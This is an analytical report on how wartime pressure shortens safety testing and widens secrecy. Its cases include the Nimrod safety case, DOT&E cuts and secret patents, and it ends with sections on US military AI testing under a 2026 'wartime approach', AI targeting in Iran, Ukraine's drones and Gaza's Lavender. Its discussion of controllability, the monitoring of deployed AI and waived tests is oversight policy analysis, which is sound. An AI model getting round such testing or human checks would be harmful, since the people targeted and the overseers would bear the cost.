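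The last good chance to find the danger came between 2001 and 2005, when the ministry commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod. A safety case identifies an aircraft's hazards and explains how operators control them. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40 percent of the hazards open and did not tell the ministry. The ministry's team then classified the fire risk from the duct as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

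Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, called the safety case a "lamentable job from start to finish". He said in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that hardly anyone at the Nimrods' home base knew the safety case existed. The people with the most experience of leaks and worn parts had therefore contributed nothing to it.

The Haddon-Cave review put much of the blame on peacetime savings and reorganisation. After a 1998 defence review, the ministry's new logistics organisation came under heavy pressure to cut its costs by 20 percent in five years. A former senior officer, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, recalled that promotion had once required mastering airworthiness but by 2004 required mastering budgets instead. War also contributed, because operations in Kosovo,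 Afghanistan and Iraq increased the demands on the ageing Nimrod.

*Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a statement issued that December, reports that the ministry accepted 80 of 84 recommendations. One led to the Military Aviation Authority, which began work in April 2010. This regulator is part of the ministry but separate from the teams that buy and operate aircraft.

### Laws for buying in a hurry

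Governments have written several rules to let officials buy equipment quickly. They differ in whether they touch safety review at all.

| Rule | What officials may skip | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| First War Powers Act, Title II (US, 1941) | Ordinary law on making and changing contracts, including competitive bidding | A ban on paying contractors a percentage of their costs as profit |
| Public Law 85-804 (US, 1958) | Much of the same contract law during a national emergency, but not competition rules | The same ban, senior approval, and notice to Congress for the largest sums |
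| Rapid acquisition authority (US, 2002, widened in 2004) | Laws and rules on requirements, testing and choice of supplier, for urgent combat needs | A short operational assessment |
| Urgent operational requirements (UK) | The ministry's usual budget and approval timetable | The ministry's safety rules, and a decision after the operation on whether to keep the equipment |

The two contract laws can affect safety even though they do not mention testing. Under Public Law 85-804, the government can promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work. This persuades companies to make things they would otherwise refuse to make, such as vaccines against biological weapons. It also gives them less reason to look for faults, because the government will pay for an accident.

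Under the rapid acquisition authority, testers must still assess the equipment and report any shortcomings to the person deciding whether to deploy it. But the law does not allow the process to make a shortcoming the deciding factor. Testers therefore cannot block a deployment, and their work counts as safety review only if the person deciding is willing to act on it. In 2026 the Pentagon also had a board that could waive testing rules for AI.

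Britain's system of urgent requirements grew out of procedures like those used for the Falklands Nimrods. The Treasury has usually paid for most of the equipment from a reserve, so units do not have to wait for the next defence budget. Each purchase is meant for a particular operation. If the equipment is then kept permanently, the emergency no longer justifies skipping a full review, so that is the natural time to carry one out.

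### Armoured vehicles with the tests kept in

The American programme for mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicles (MRAPs) shows how an army can field vehicles quickly and still test them. These heavy trucks have V-shaped hulls that deflect blasts from bombs buried in the road. Marines in Iraq asked for 1,169 of them in February 2005, but large orders came only in 2007, after Robert Gates, the defence secretary, made the vehicles his department's top priority. Arguments over need and money caused most of the two-year delay, so cutting tests would not have shortened it.

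Once the department decided to hurry, it signed contracts with nine companies and told them to use proven parts. Each supplied a few vehicles to Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, where engineers set off explosives under them. The department placed production orders while testing continued. It tested blast protection early, because a vehicle that failed those tests would be useless for its main purpose, and left much of the reliability and handling testing until later. Test results could still change its decisions, and in mid-2007 it cancelled an order for 100 vehicles from Oshkosh Truck after they performed disappointingly at Aberdeen.

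Testing in this order let less deadly faults through. The vehicles were tall and heavy, and some rolled over on weak roads or into canals, drowning people inside. The army responded with rollover training, and in 2009 the department ordered a lighter model for Afghanistan's rough roads. The programme cost more than $40 billion, and whether it was worth the money is disputed. Gates credited the vehicles with saving thousands of lives, but the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan argued that they protected troops little better than much cheaper armoured Humvees.

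### The Pentagon's independent test office

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office was separate from the services that wanted the vehicles, oversaw the MRAP tests. Congress created the office in 1983. A letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites two of the scandals behind the decision, M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the failed tests of an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York. In 1986 Congress added live-fire testing to the office's responsibilities, after allegations that army officials had misled legislators about the Bradley armoured vehicle.

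Operational testing examines whether a weapon is useful in combat, since a weapon can meet its technical specification and still not be useful. The services run most of the tests. DOT&E approves the plans, checks the results and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. By law, major weapons cannot move from low-rate to full production until DOT&E has reported. This limits the cost of concurrency, as building five trucks a month does. The office is not fully independent, since the secretary also wants weapons delivered, but reporting directly to Congress partly compensates for this.

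On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. It said the reorganization would save more than $300 million a year. It also ended the office's contractor support within a week.

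The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), which lists 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January. Other counts of the original civilian staff range from 82, in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), to 126, in the senator's letter. The cut was deep by any of these counts, though the department had reversed part of it by January.

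The number of weapons programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 to 173. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, notes that some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as the end of testing or cancellation, but others did not. According to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025), DOT&E stopped overseeing operational tests of the army's new rifle, the XM7, even though Congress had created the office partly because a rifle failed in Vietnam.

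GAO accepted that the changes had simplified some procedures. But DOT&E's remaining staff told the auditors that they had more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they did not know well. They warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults. They also feared that the services might use a fast-track route, the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid testing requirements. By February 2026 only 15 of about 110 efforts on that route were on DOT&E's list. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), however, the acting director wrote that the office had continued to provide rigorous and independent evaluation.

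On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a profile of American weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). This concern is plausible but weaker for reports that anyone could have copied years earlier. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, republished the documents and argued that removing them appeared to break federal law, which requires an unclassified annual report and public access to it.

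It is too early to know whether a dangerous weapon has passed review because of the cut. The order for the cut came the year before the war with Iran, so the war did not cause it. As with the Nimrod, officials weakened safety review to save money and time before the heaviest demands arrived.

### How quickly a fault shows itself

Concurrency relies on users to find what testers miss, so it works best for faults that appear often. Suppose 30 aircraft each fly ten times a month. A fault that starts a fire once in 50 flights will cause about six fires a month, and engineers will soon know that something is wrong. One that does so once in 10,000 flights will take 33 months, on average, to cause its first fire, and by then the engineers who designed the part may have moved to other work.

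A clean record can also be too reassuring. If a fleet refuels 1,000 times without a fire, the risk could still be as high as one in 333 per refuelling, because a risk of that size would produce such a record about 5 percent of the time. At that risk, a crew that refuels 100 times would have a 26 percent chance of a fire. The belief that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long had this weakness, and it also overlooked the aircraft's ageing.

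The B-29's engine faults were hard to miss. The fatal crash came within five months of the first flight, and within weeks engineers were changing the fuel system and fire protection. The *Schenectady* broke in view of a shipyard, and the Navy had a board at work within months. The faults remained, but the people responsible knew about them and could reduce the danger.

The Nimrod's warning signs were easier to tolerate because fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s did not destroy an aircraft, and crews and engineers came to regard them as normal. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. This should have prompted a search for fuel near the ducts, but the fleet kept flying. XV230 caught fire less than two years later, 24 years after engineers hurried to fit the first Nimrod with a refuelling probe.

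## What does wartime secrecy do to publication, and does it end with the war?

External scrutiny depends on publication, and the US government has three main legal tools to stop people from publishing technical information. All three are compulsory, unlike the voluntary halt to fission papers in 1940, and two apply even to people who have never worked for the government.

### Three legal tools

Under an ordinary patent, the inventor explains the invention to the public and in return gets the sole right to profit from it for some years. A patent secrecy order suspends this exchange. The patent office withholds the patent, and the inventor can go to prison for describing the invention without permission. Congress first authorised these orders in 1917 and revived them in July 1940, 17 months before the United States entered the Second World War.

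Classification by executive order covers information that the government owns or controls. The president sets the rules, and officials apply them by marking documents secret. The rules don't normally restrict a privately funded chemist who has never seen classified material.

Congress created the category of "restricted data" in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It covers all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material for them, and using that material to generate power, except what officials have decided to release. On the usual reading of the Act, a student's sketch of a workable bomb would be secret as soon as it was drawn, without an official having to classify it. Lawyers call such information "born classified". The government has tested its power to stop publication of restricted data in court only once, without a clear result, according to the encyclopedia article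 *Restricted Data*. In 1979 it obtained an order stopping the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material.

| Tool | Does it cover private work? | When does it end? |
|---|---|---|
| Patent secrecy order | Yes, once the inventor applies for a patent | After a year unless renewed, but later in a war or national emergency |
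| Classification by executive order | Not normally | On a set date or event, unless officials make an exception |
| Restricted data | Yes, on the usual reading | Only when officials decide to release it |

### Secret patents in the Second World War

Daniel Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, estimates that the patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 applications, covering technologies including radar, codes and synthetic rubber. Any one of the four reviewing agencies could have an invention made secret, but all four had to agree to release it, and the inventor could not appeal. Gross considers the reviewers generally careful, but the military's own patent board told the Joint Chiefs of Staff in June 1945 that its policy was to impose secrecy whenever it was in doubt, according to the House Committee on Government Operations'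 *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

To measure later invention, Gross counted citations, which are references in later patents to earlier related work. Officials had picked out important inventions, which attract more citations anyway, so a simple comparison of secret and open patents would mislead. Gross therefore used the sudden end of the programme. The patent office cancelled nearly all remaining secrecy orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 might have been hidden for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross measured the gap in citations between secret and open patents of the same type and year, then checked whether secret patents did relatively worse if they dated from early in the war. If officials chose equally important inventions throughout the war, their choices can't explain a change in the gap.

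The citation gap was larger for early patents, but only among firms and inventors without government research contracts. Their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive at least one later citation than those from 1940. Patents that officials had reviewed and left open showed no such pattern, and neither did those of government contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the original. This suggests that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-up inventions but did not permanently suppress the original work.

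Some firms also left the affected fields. Gross estimates that, allowing for pre-war records, a firm whose wartime applications in a field all became secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–50 than a firm with hardly any secret applications. For firms with fewer than 20 patents before 1940, the estimated difference was 67 percentage points.

The evidence on commercial use comes from a single company, DuPont. Gross searched five of its product catalogues, dated 1938 to 1956, for 572 chemical terms that were new in wartime patent titles. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but almost none from secret patents did in the 1944 and 1946 editions. The difference had disappeared by 1949. But catalogues show only open sales. The House Committee quotes a petroleum official who wrote in 1943 that companies were already using many secret inventions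 under licence. The official worried that secrecy would give owners too long a monopoly, because a patent's 17 years began only when the Patent Office issued it.

Patents did not list citations until 1947, so Gross could not see which earlier inventions people built on during the war. The study identifies only about three-quarters of the secret applications and leaves out those of the Manhattan Project. Firms that patented less may have kept inventing and guarded the results as trade secrets, though Gross doubts this because small firms reacted most. The total harm to the country is also unknown. The fields with the most secrecy were growing quickly both before and after the war.

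De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (*Do patents enable disclosure?*, 2024) studied patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that spent time under secrecy orders, about four years on average. Nobody can cite a hidden patent, so the researchers counted citations to the older patents it built on and compared them with citations to similar older patents that had led to open inventions. Follow-on inventions were about 40 percent rarer while the orders were in force, and the shortfall continued afterwards. It also appeared among firms outside the defence industry, so it is not just a wartime effect. Officials chose which inventions to hide, so matching similar patents may not remove every difference between the two groups.

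### Building on work and finding its mistakes

Secrecy prevents outsiders from building on hidden work and from finding mistakes in it. Both studies measure only the loss of later inventions. A citation shows that someone made something related, but not whether anyone noticed that the original was dangerous, and patent examiners check whether an invention is new, not whether it is safe.

An example shows how large the other loss could be. Suppose ten people inside a secret project check a calculation, and each has a 5 percent chance of noticing a serious error. Together they have a 40 percent chance of catching it (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). If 200 outsiders also read the calculation, each with only a 1 percent chance of noticing the error, the total rises to 92 percent. The 40 percent is probably too high, since people who trained and work together tend to miss the same things, and the 92 percent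 assumes that all 200 outsiders read the calculation, which they may not.

The real evidence consists of individual cases. One is the miscalculation of the Castle Bravo explosion, although outsiders might have missed the lithium error too. Wellerstein describes another case, this one about policy. Because so few people had considered the bomb's long-term consequences, the United States ended the war believing that there was a single atomic "secret" and that its monopoly could last. Both beliefs were wrong, and physicists outside government could have explained why if they had known what to discuss.

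Congress recognised both losses in 1946, when the Atomic Energy Act called for a "free interchange of ideas and criticisms", subject to the country's defence. The distinction between ideas and criticisms matters for the 2026 halt to US reports on AI models, because a test report is useful mainly for finding faults and much less for building a rival product.

### What opened after 1945

Much of the wartime secrecy ended with the war. The most important secret was that an atomic bomb could work, and Quist points out in *Security Classification of Information* that the bombing of Hiroshima revealed it to everyone. Days later the government published the Smyth Report, its account of how the project had made the bomb. General Groves commissioned the report partly to control what scientists disclosed. According to Ord, Groves expected them to talk once they went home, and a published report set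 a clear line beyond which they could be prosecuted.

Quist lists the rules for what could go in. A fact had to help readers understand the project or help scientists in their work. It had to be something competent scientists already knew or could guess. It also had to have no real bearing on bomb production, or be something a team of 15 could discover within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

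In November 1945 Groves asked the physicist Richard Tolman to draft a policy for releasing more information. Tolman's committee of seven scientists, which included Oppenheimer, doubted that hiding science could make the country safer in the long run. They accepted that close control might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that it would weaken the country "disastrously" perhaps twenty years later. Officials adopted the committee's criteria in March 1946 and had released about 500 documents by the end of the year.

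| Information | When it became public |
|---|---|
| General account of the bomb project | August 1945 |
| Most secret wartime patents | From 30 November 1945 |
| Basic atomic science | In stages, all of it by 1953 |
| Civilian nuclear power technology | Mostly from 1955, all of it by 1959 |
| The 1947 instruction to hide human experiments | December 1994 |
| Full details of about 250 deliberate radiation releases in New Mexico | 1994 |
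| Detailed bomb design | Still mostly secret |

The health records came out decades after the reactor designs. A House subcommittee described some of the radiation experiments in 1986, and the Energy Department began releasing large numbers of documents in December 1993. The 1947 instruction came out a year later, as Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) reported. The Los Angeles Times (1995) described the late disclosure of the New Mexico releases. The full estimate of cancers from the Trinity test did not come out until 2020, though secrecy was not the only reason.

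The order of release makes sense if secrecy ends soonest where someone presses for it to end. Companies wanted reactor technology and knew roughly what the government was keeping from them, while a patient who had never heard the word "plutonium" could not ask for the file. The presidential committee that investigated the experiments concluded in 1995 that the radiation had probably done less harm than the secrecy and later dishonesty about it (AIP, *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments*, 1995). This is a judgement rather than a measurement, because there is no common scale for cancers and lost trust.

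### The return of secret patents

The mass release of patents did not last. The House Committee traced the number of secrecy orders up to 1980, and Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the patent office's recent figures.

| Date | Secrecy orders in force |
|---|---|
| March 1944 | 7,397 |
| December 1945 | 799 |
| July 1951 | 3,435 |
| December 1958 | 6,149 |
| September 2020 | 5,915 |
| September 2024 | 6,471 |

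By 2025, 6,543 secrecy orders were in force, according to the video *Your patent sucks*. That is close to the wartime level, but the patent office now receives far more applications and makes a much smaller share of them secret. The share was about one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015, compared with one in 25 during the war. Today's total is high mainly because agencies keep renewing old orders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* explains that the lightest kind of order restricts exports but lets the inventor disclose the invention for legitimate business purposes, and 145 of the 356 new orders in fiscal 2024 were of this kind. The number of new orders has still risen steeply, from 45 in fiscal 2020 to 356 in fiscal 2024.

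Congress made patent secrecy permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, during the Korean War. The act added a right of appeal and required agencies to renew each order every year. But orders issued during a national emergency could last without renewal until six months after it ended, and President Truman had declared one in December 1950. That emergency outlasted the war by 25 years, so agencies did not have to review the orders it covered until 1979. As of 1980, no court had ruled on whether a secrecy order was justified.

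A secrecy order can outlast its purpose, as one case in the House Committee's report shows. In 1963 the patent office imposed a secrecy order on a patent application for magnetic tiles that absorb radar. The tiles themselves were also classified, and by 1970 the manufacturer had 27,000 pounds of scrap that it could destroy only in a special furnace, at great expense. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September to solve the problem, but the secrecy order on the patent application remained until February 1975.

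### Did secrecy slow the spread of the bomb?

Imperfect secrecy can still be worthwhile. Publication gives a dangerous design to every government and criminal group at once, and nobody can take it back, whereas a spy usually gives it to one government. A delay of a few years may be long enough to build defences or negotiate a treaty.

Some evidence suggests that secrecy can cause such a delay. Gross tracked new technical words from the titles of secret patents in other patents and a large collection of books. Their use jumped in 1945, as the secrecy orders were ending, which suggests that the inventions had largely stayed out of print until then. Ord reports a common estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. If stolen information helped a country with excellent physicists that much, withholding it probably slowed countries that had no spies at Los Alamos.

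But secrecy failed against the Soviet Union, the most important rival after 1945. Soviet agents got the plutonium bomb's design from Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, and Klaus Fuchs, a German-born member of the British team there. By one Soviet estimate, spies supplied about 10,000 typed pages on atomic research. The Smyth Report, from which most Americans first learned how their government had made the bomb, mainly confirmed for Moscow what its spies had already sent. Soviet scientists also found a clue in the secrecy itself when they noticed that prominent American physicists had stopped publishing in journals.

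The argument for secrecy is strong for knowledge that helps someone build a weapon, such as the bomb's design, which other governments would have read if Groves had published it. The argument is much weaker for the project's cost, the radiation readings near ranches in New Mexico or the injections given to hospital patients. Hiroshima removed the wartime reason for not warning the ranchers about fallout, but they still received no warning.

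Facts that are useful both for safety and for building a weapon are the hardest to handle under secrecy. Anyone who runs a reactor needs to know that xenon can shut it down, as it did at Hanford, and so does a rival trying to make plutonium. The first version of the Smyth Report mentioned the problem in one sentence, which officials removed from the next version. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and realized from the deletion that the xenon problem was important.

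## What did a declared wartime approach change in the testing of military AI?

In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to weigh the risks of AI "as if we were at war". The war with Iran began seven weeks later, on 28 February. Officials had loosened the rules before the fighting began, and had already cut the Pentagon's weapons-testing office in 2025.

### The January strategy

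Hegseth signed the order on 9 January as an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the defence department's secondary name since 2025. The strategy describes military AI as a race and tells officials to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The unclassified text gives no estimate of either risk. Hegseth in effect gave the same answer to the delay inequality for every AI system, although the answer should differ between a program that drafts letters and one that picks targets.

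He told the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads the department's adoption of AI, to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release. Such a short deadline is harder on testers when the models change often. If testers needed 90 days to learn where a model fails at reading satellite images, and the department replaced the model every 60 days, soldiers would always be using a model whose faults were not fully known. Testers could avoid this by starting before the public release, or by repeating only the tests whose results a new version might change.

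Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth called for eliminating "blockers to" a list that includes test and evaluation and certification. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and the word "other" puts testing among those policies, though "blockers to" testing could by itself mean obstacles that slow testing down. Hegseth also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

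The board cannot cancel the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons. But the department itself wrote many of the rules specific to military AI, including its ethical principles and its directive on autonomous weapons. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers, limit how long they last or report them to Congress.

The board is also organizationally close to the people who need results. It belongs to the under secretary for research and engineering, who receives monthly reports on the department's priority AI projects. The CDAO, which oversees both the adoption of AI and its responsible use, has answered to the same under secretary since August 2025, according to GAO's October 2026 audit *Artificial Intelligence*. Hegseth ordered measures of deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, but none of errors. He also ordered a ranking of further projects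 by speed and impact. The only new quality benchmark, for "model objectivity", is meant to exclude models with ideological tuning.

### What the president's memorandum kept

On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces. It rescinded President Biden's October 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, and its "associated guidance". A framework issued with NSM-25 had prohibited some uses of AI and required agencies to test high-impact systems under realistic conditions before relying on them.

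NSPM-11 still requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. One rule on changes after testing is stricter than before. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects the value of a test because a supplier cannot quietly replace the tested model, but it could also delay the repair of a dangerous fault while the supplier waits for permission.

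Two former officials responded fairly calmly to the memorandum in separate essays for the Council on Foreign Relations, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz, who worked on military AI policy at the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out the accountability provisions. Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency (NSA), argues that the memorandum requires speed and safeguards together. He also observes that it brings testing in-house, whereas the Biden administration sent frontier models to a civilian standards body. In-house testing can be thorough, but it is closed to outside review.

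Kane and Chaudhry (2026) are more critical in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, objecting that Trump made no office responsible for assurance and directed no money to it. This is mostly fair, though the memorandum does give the NSA a leading role in drafting test methods. It also calls for a range for testing national security AI, but only if Congress funds it.

Trump gave the defence department 90 days, until 3 September, to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The department and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods to the White House. By early December there was no sign that either document had been made public. Officials may have submitted the test methods on time and kept them secret, since the memorandum allows classified versions and provides for publication only "where appropriate".

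### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) requires realistic testing and, for some weapons, a review by senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive dates from 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the department last revised it in January 2023. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review. This wartime exception long predates the declared wartime approach.

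A week after Trump ordered the update, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks of any revision that compressed testing or reduced commanders' judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). Outsiders would struggle to judge a new version even if they could read it, because the department has said little about how it applied the old version to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

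The revision also has to settle what counts as a weapon. The 2023 directive covers weapons that select and engage targets, such as some drones and missiles. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for newer AI. A program that only recommends targets to a human officer can fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. If the department adopted that definition, targeting software would face the same reviews as an armed drone. Otherwise, even a stricter directive could leave out the most heavily used military AI.

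Meanwhile, planning for the weapons has continued. On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which its organisers intend to have operating by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the organisers will consult Congress about the command's legal powers by the end of December. If Congress does not legislate, they expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

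### Who was left to do the checking

The department's Responsible AI programme was struggling before the January strategy. It began with ethical principles in 2020, and in 2022 officials set out 64 pieces of work to put them into practice. In April 2026, GAO found 29 of these unfinished. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that only three of the ten posts in the division in charge were filled that February. A council meant to resolve problems across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025 because staff were busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. The strategy did not cause these problems, but it asked for faster fielding from a department with few people to check the results.

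GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including tools for recognising targets and processing surveillance, and NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the results. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, which may be a good sign that the teams were looking for them. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's Responsible AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage.

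The survey shows that such gaps exist, but ten projects are too few to show how common they are among the 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and define the council's duties, but had done neither by 22 October.

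The testing workload has also grown. On 1 May the department raised the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of its Claude model. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department did not add evaluators or testing facilities to match.

### AI in the war with Iran

US Central Command, which ran the war, used Claude through the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by the software company Palantir. Maven began in 2017 as a project to detect objects in images and video. By 2026 officers were using it with Claude to suggest and rank targets. Anthropic and Palantir had announced in November 2024 that they would offer Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies, so its use in Maven did not originate with the January strategy.

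Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets this way in the first 24 hours, more than twice the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. They also cite the book *Project Maven* for a later pace of 5,000 targets in one day.

People may have checked every target even at a fast tempo, because many can work at once. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but if each took one analyst half an hour, 21 analysts on duty at all times could check them all. Five thousand targets a day would require about 104. A large headquarters could find that many people, though it would need several shifts, and every analyst would need enough information to disagree with the machine's recommendations. People also tend to trust a fluent recommendation with precise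 coordinates, a habit known as automation bias. The number of reviewers matters less if most accept whatever appears on the screen.

The best-known error of the war happened on its first day, when a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials reported more than 150 deaths, most of them children. In March The New York Times reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible. Planners had apparently relied on outdated intelligence that showed the school as part of a neighbouring military base.

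The reported cause was old data, which could also have misled officers working with paper maps. It does not connect the strike to a fault in Claude or Maven, or to a skipped test. A link between shortened AI testing and a wrong strike remains unproven. To establish one, investigators would need to know which version of the model was running, what it had recommended, which tests it had been through and what the officer checked before approving the strike. The military holds those records, and many are likely to be classified.

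Even so, the strike is relevant to what testers should examine. A model might read every document correctly and still recommend a school as a target because one of them is ten years old. Testers would miss this problem if they tested only the model, but they might find it if they tested the whole process with some deliberately outdated records mixed in.

### Ukraine's fast admission of drones

Shortening approval has let Ukraine's army get new weapons sooner. Before the full-scale Russian invasion of 2022, a new weapon could take years to pass through state trials and formal adoption. Under wartime rules, the defence ministry can admit a drone "to operation" after a much shorter set of checks, often within weeks or months. The ministry used this route in September 2023 for the Saker Scout, a drone whose software recognises military vehicles. That October, its makers told New Scientist that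 it had carried out attacks without a human operator, on a small scale.

Battlefield feedback replaced part of the missing testing. Soldiers tell manufacturers what failed, sometimes directly, and manufacturers change the design. Ukrainian drone units also upload videos of their hits and earn points for those that officials confirm. They spend the points on more equipment, so a drone that often misses will lose buyers. Since 2025, a government technology programme called Brave1 has also invited foreign companies to submit weapons for testing at the front.

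Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that automated guidance in the last part of a flight could raise a small attack drone's success rate from between 10 and 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent. Russian jamming often cuts the link to the pilot, and automated guidance lets the drone keep following its target without it. At a 15 percent success rate, a unit needs about seven drones for each hit. At 75 percent, it needs fewer than two. Many soldiers would probably have died in the meantime if a year of trials had delayed that improvement.

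Ukraine's conditions also favour learning by use. The drones are cheap and carry small warheads, so one failure does limited harm, and a camera usually records it. But under a points system, people learn to notice misses and reward hits. They are much less likely to notice when a drone mistakes one kind of vehicle for another and destroys it, especially when nobody can reach the wreck.

### Checks on suggested targets in Gaza

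Israel's army, by contrast, reportedly did test its system, but then reduced human review of the results. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and Local Call. They described a program called Lavender, which rated people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known militants. At its peak it had marked up to 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found the program right about 90 percent of the time. According to the officers, the army then approved its results for wide use and no longer required officers to examine why the program had chosen someone. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

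The Israeli army disputed this account. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that such systems were only tools for analysts, and that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal definition. Outsiders cannot resolve the dispute without the army's records.

If the officers are right, the sample was large enough to give a reasonable estimate of the error rate, and the problem was how commanders used it. At a 10 percent error rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been marked by mistake. Careful checks of each name could have removed many of them, so the known error rate was a reason to keep the human check. The officers also said that commanders kept asking for more targets. The estimate could go out of date if the score needed to mark someone was lowered to meet that demand, because this would add weaker cases, which are more likely to be wrong.

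Later feedback did not make up for the shorter checks either. Armies normally assess a strike afterwards to learn whom and what it hit. Abraham's sources said the army skipped this assessment for low-ranking suspects to save time. A wrongly marked man who died at home could then be recorded as a dead militant, and the program would appear to have worked.

| War | What officials shortened | What feedback could catch | What feedback could miss |
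|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | State trials before drones enter use | Jamming, lost targets, bad guidance | Accurate attacks on the wrong object |
| Gaza, by officers' accounts | Individual checks of people a program had marked | Little, where the army skipped assessment after strikes | Wrongly marked people |
| Iran | Unknown for particular systems; the January strategy allowed waivers | Missed targets and some visible disasters | Errors that leave no public trace |

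Battlefield feedback is most useful for learning whether a weapon did what its operator intended. It rarely reveals whether that intention was based on a mistake. An army that shortens technical trials for cheap drones can learn at the front much of what longer trials would have shown, but it has no similar substitute for checking who the target is.

### Negotiable rules or necessary speed?

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, criticised the new approach for making governance a negotiable exception. Normally an official has to justify skipping a test, but with a monthly board in place to remove barriers, the tester may have to justify keeping it. Hegseth explicitly made this change for data by requiring anyone who refuses a CDAO data request to explain the refusal to the under secretary within seven days.

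The rules also limit contract exceptions more tightly than test waivers. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. To keep such a company, an agency needs an exception, which can last no more than a year and must be reported to the White House within 30 days. The January strategy sets no such limits on waiving a test.

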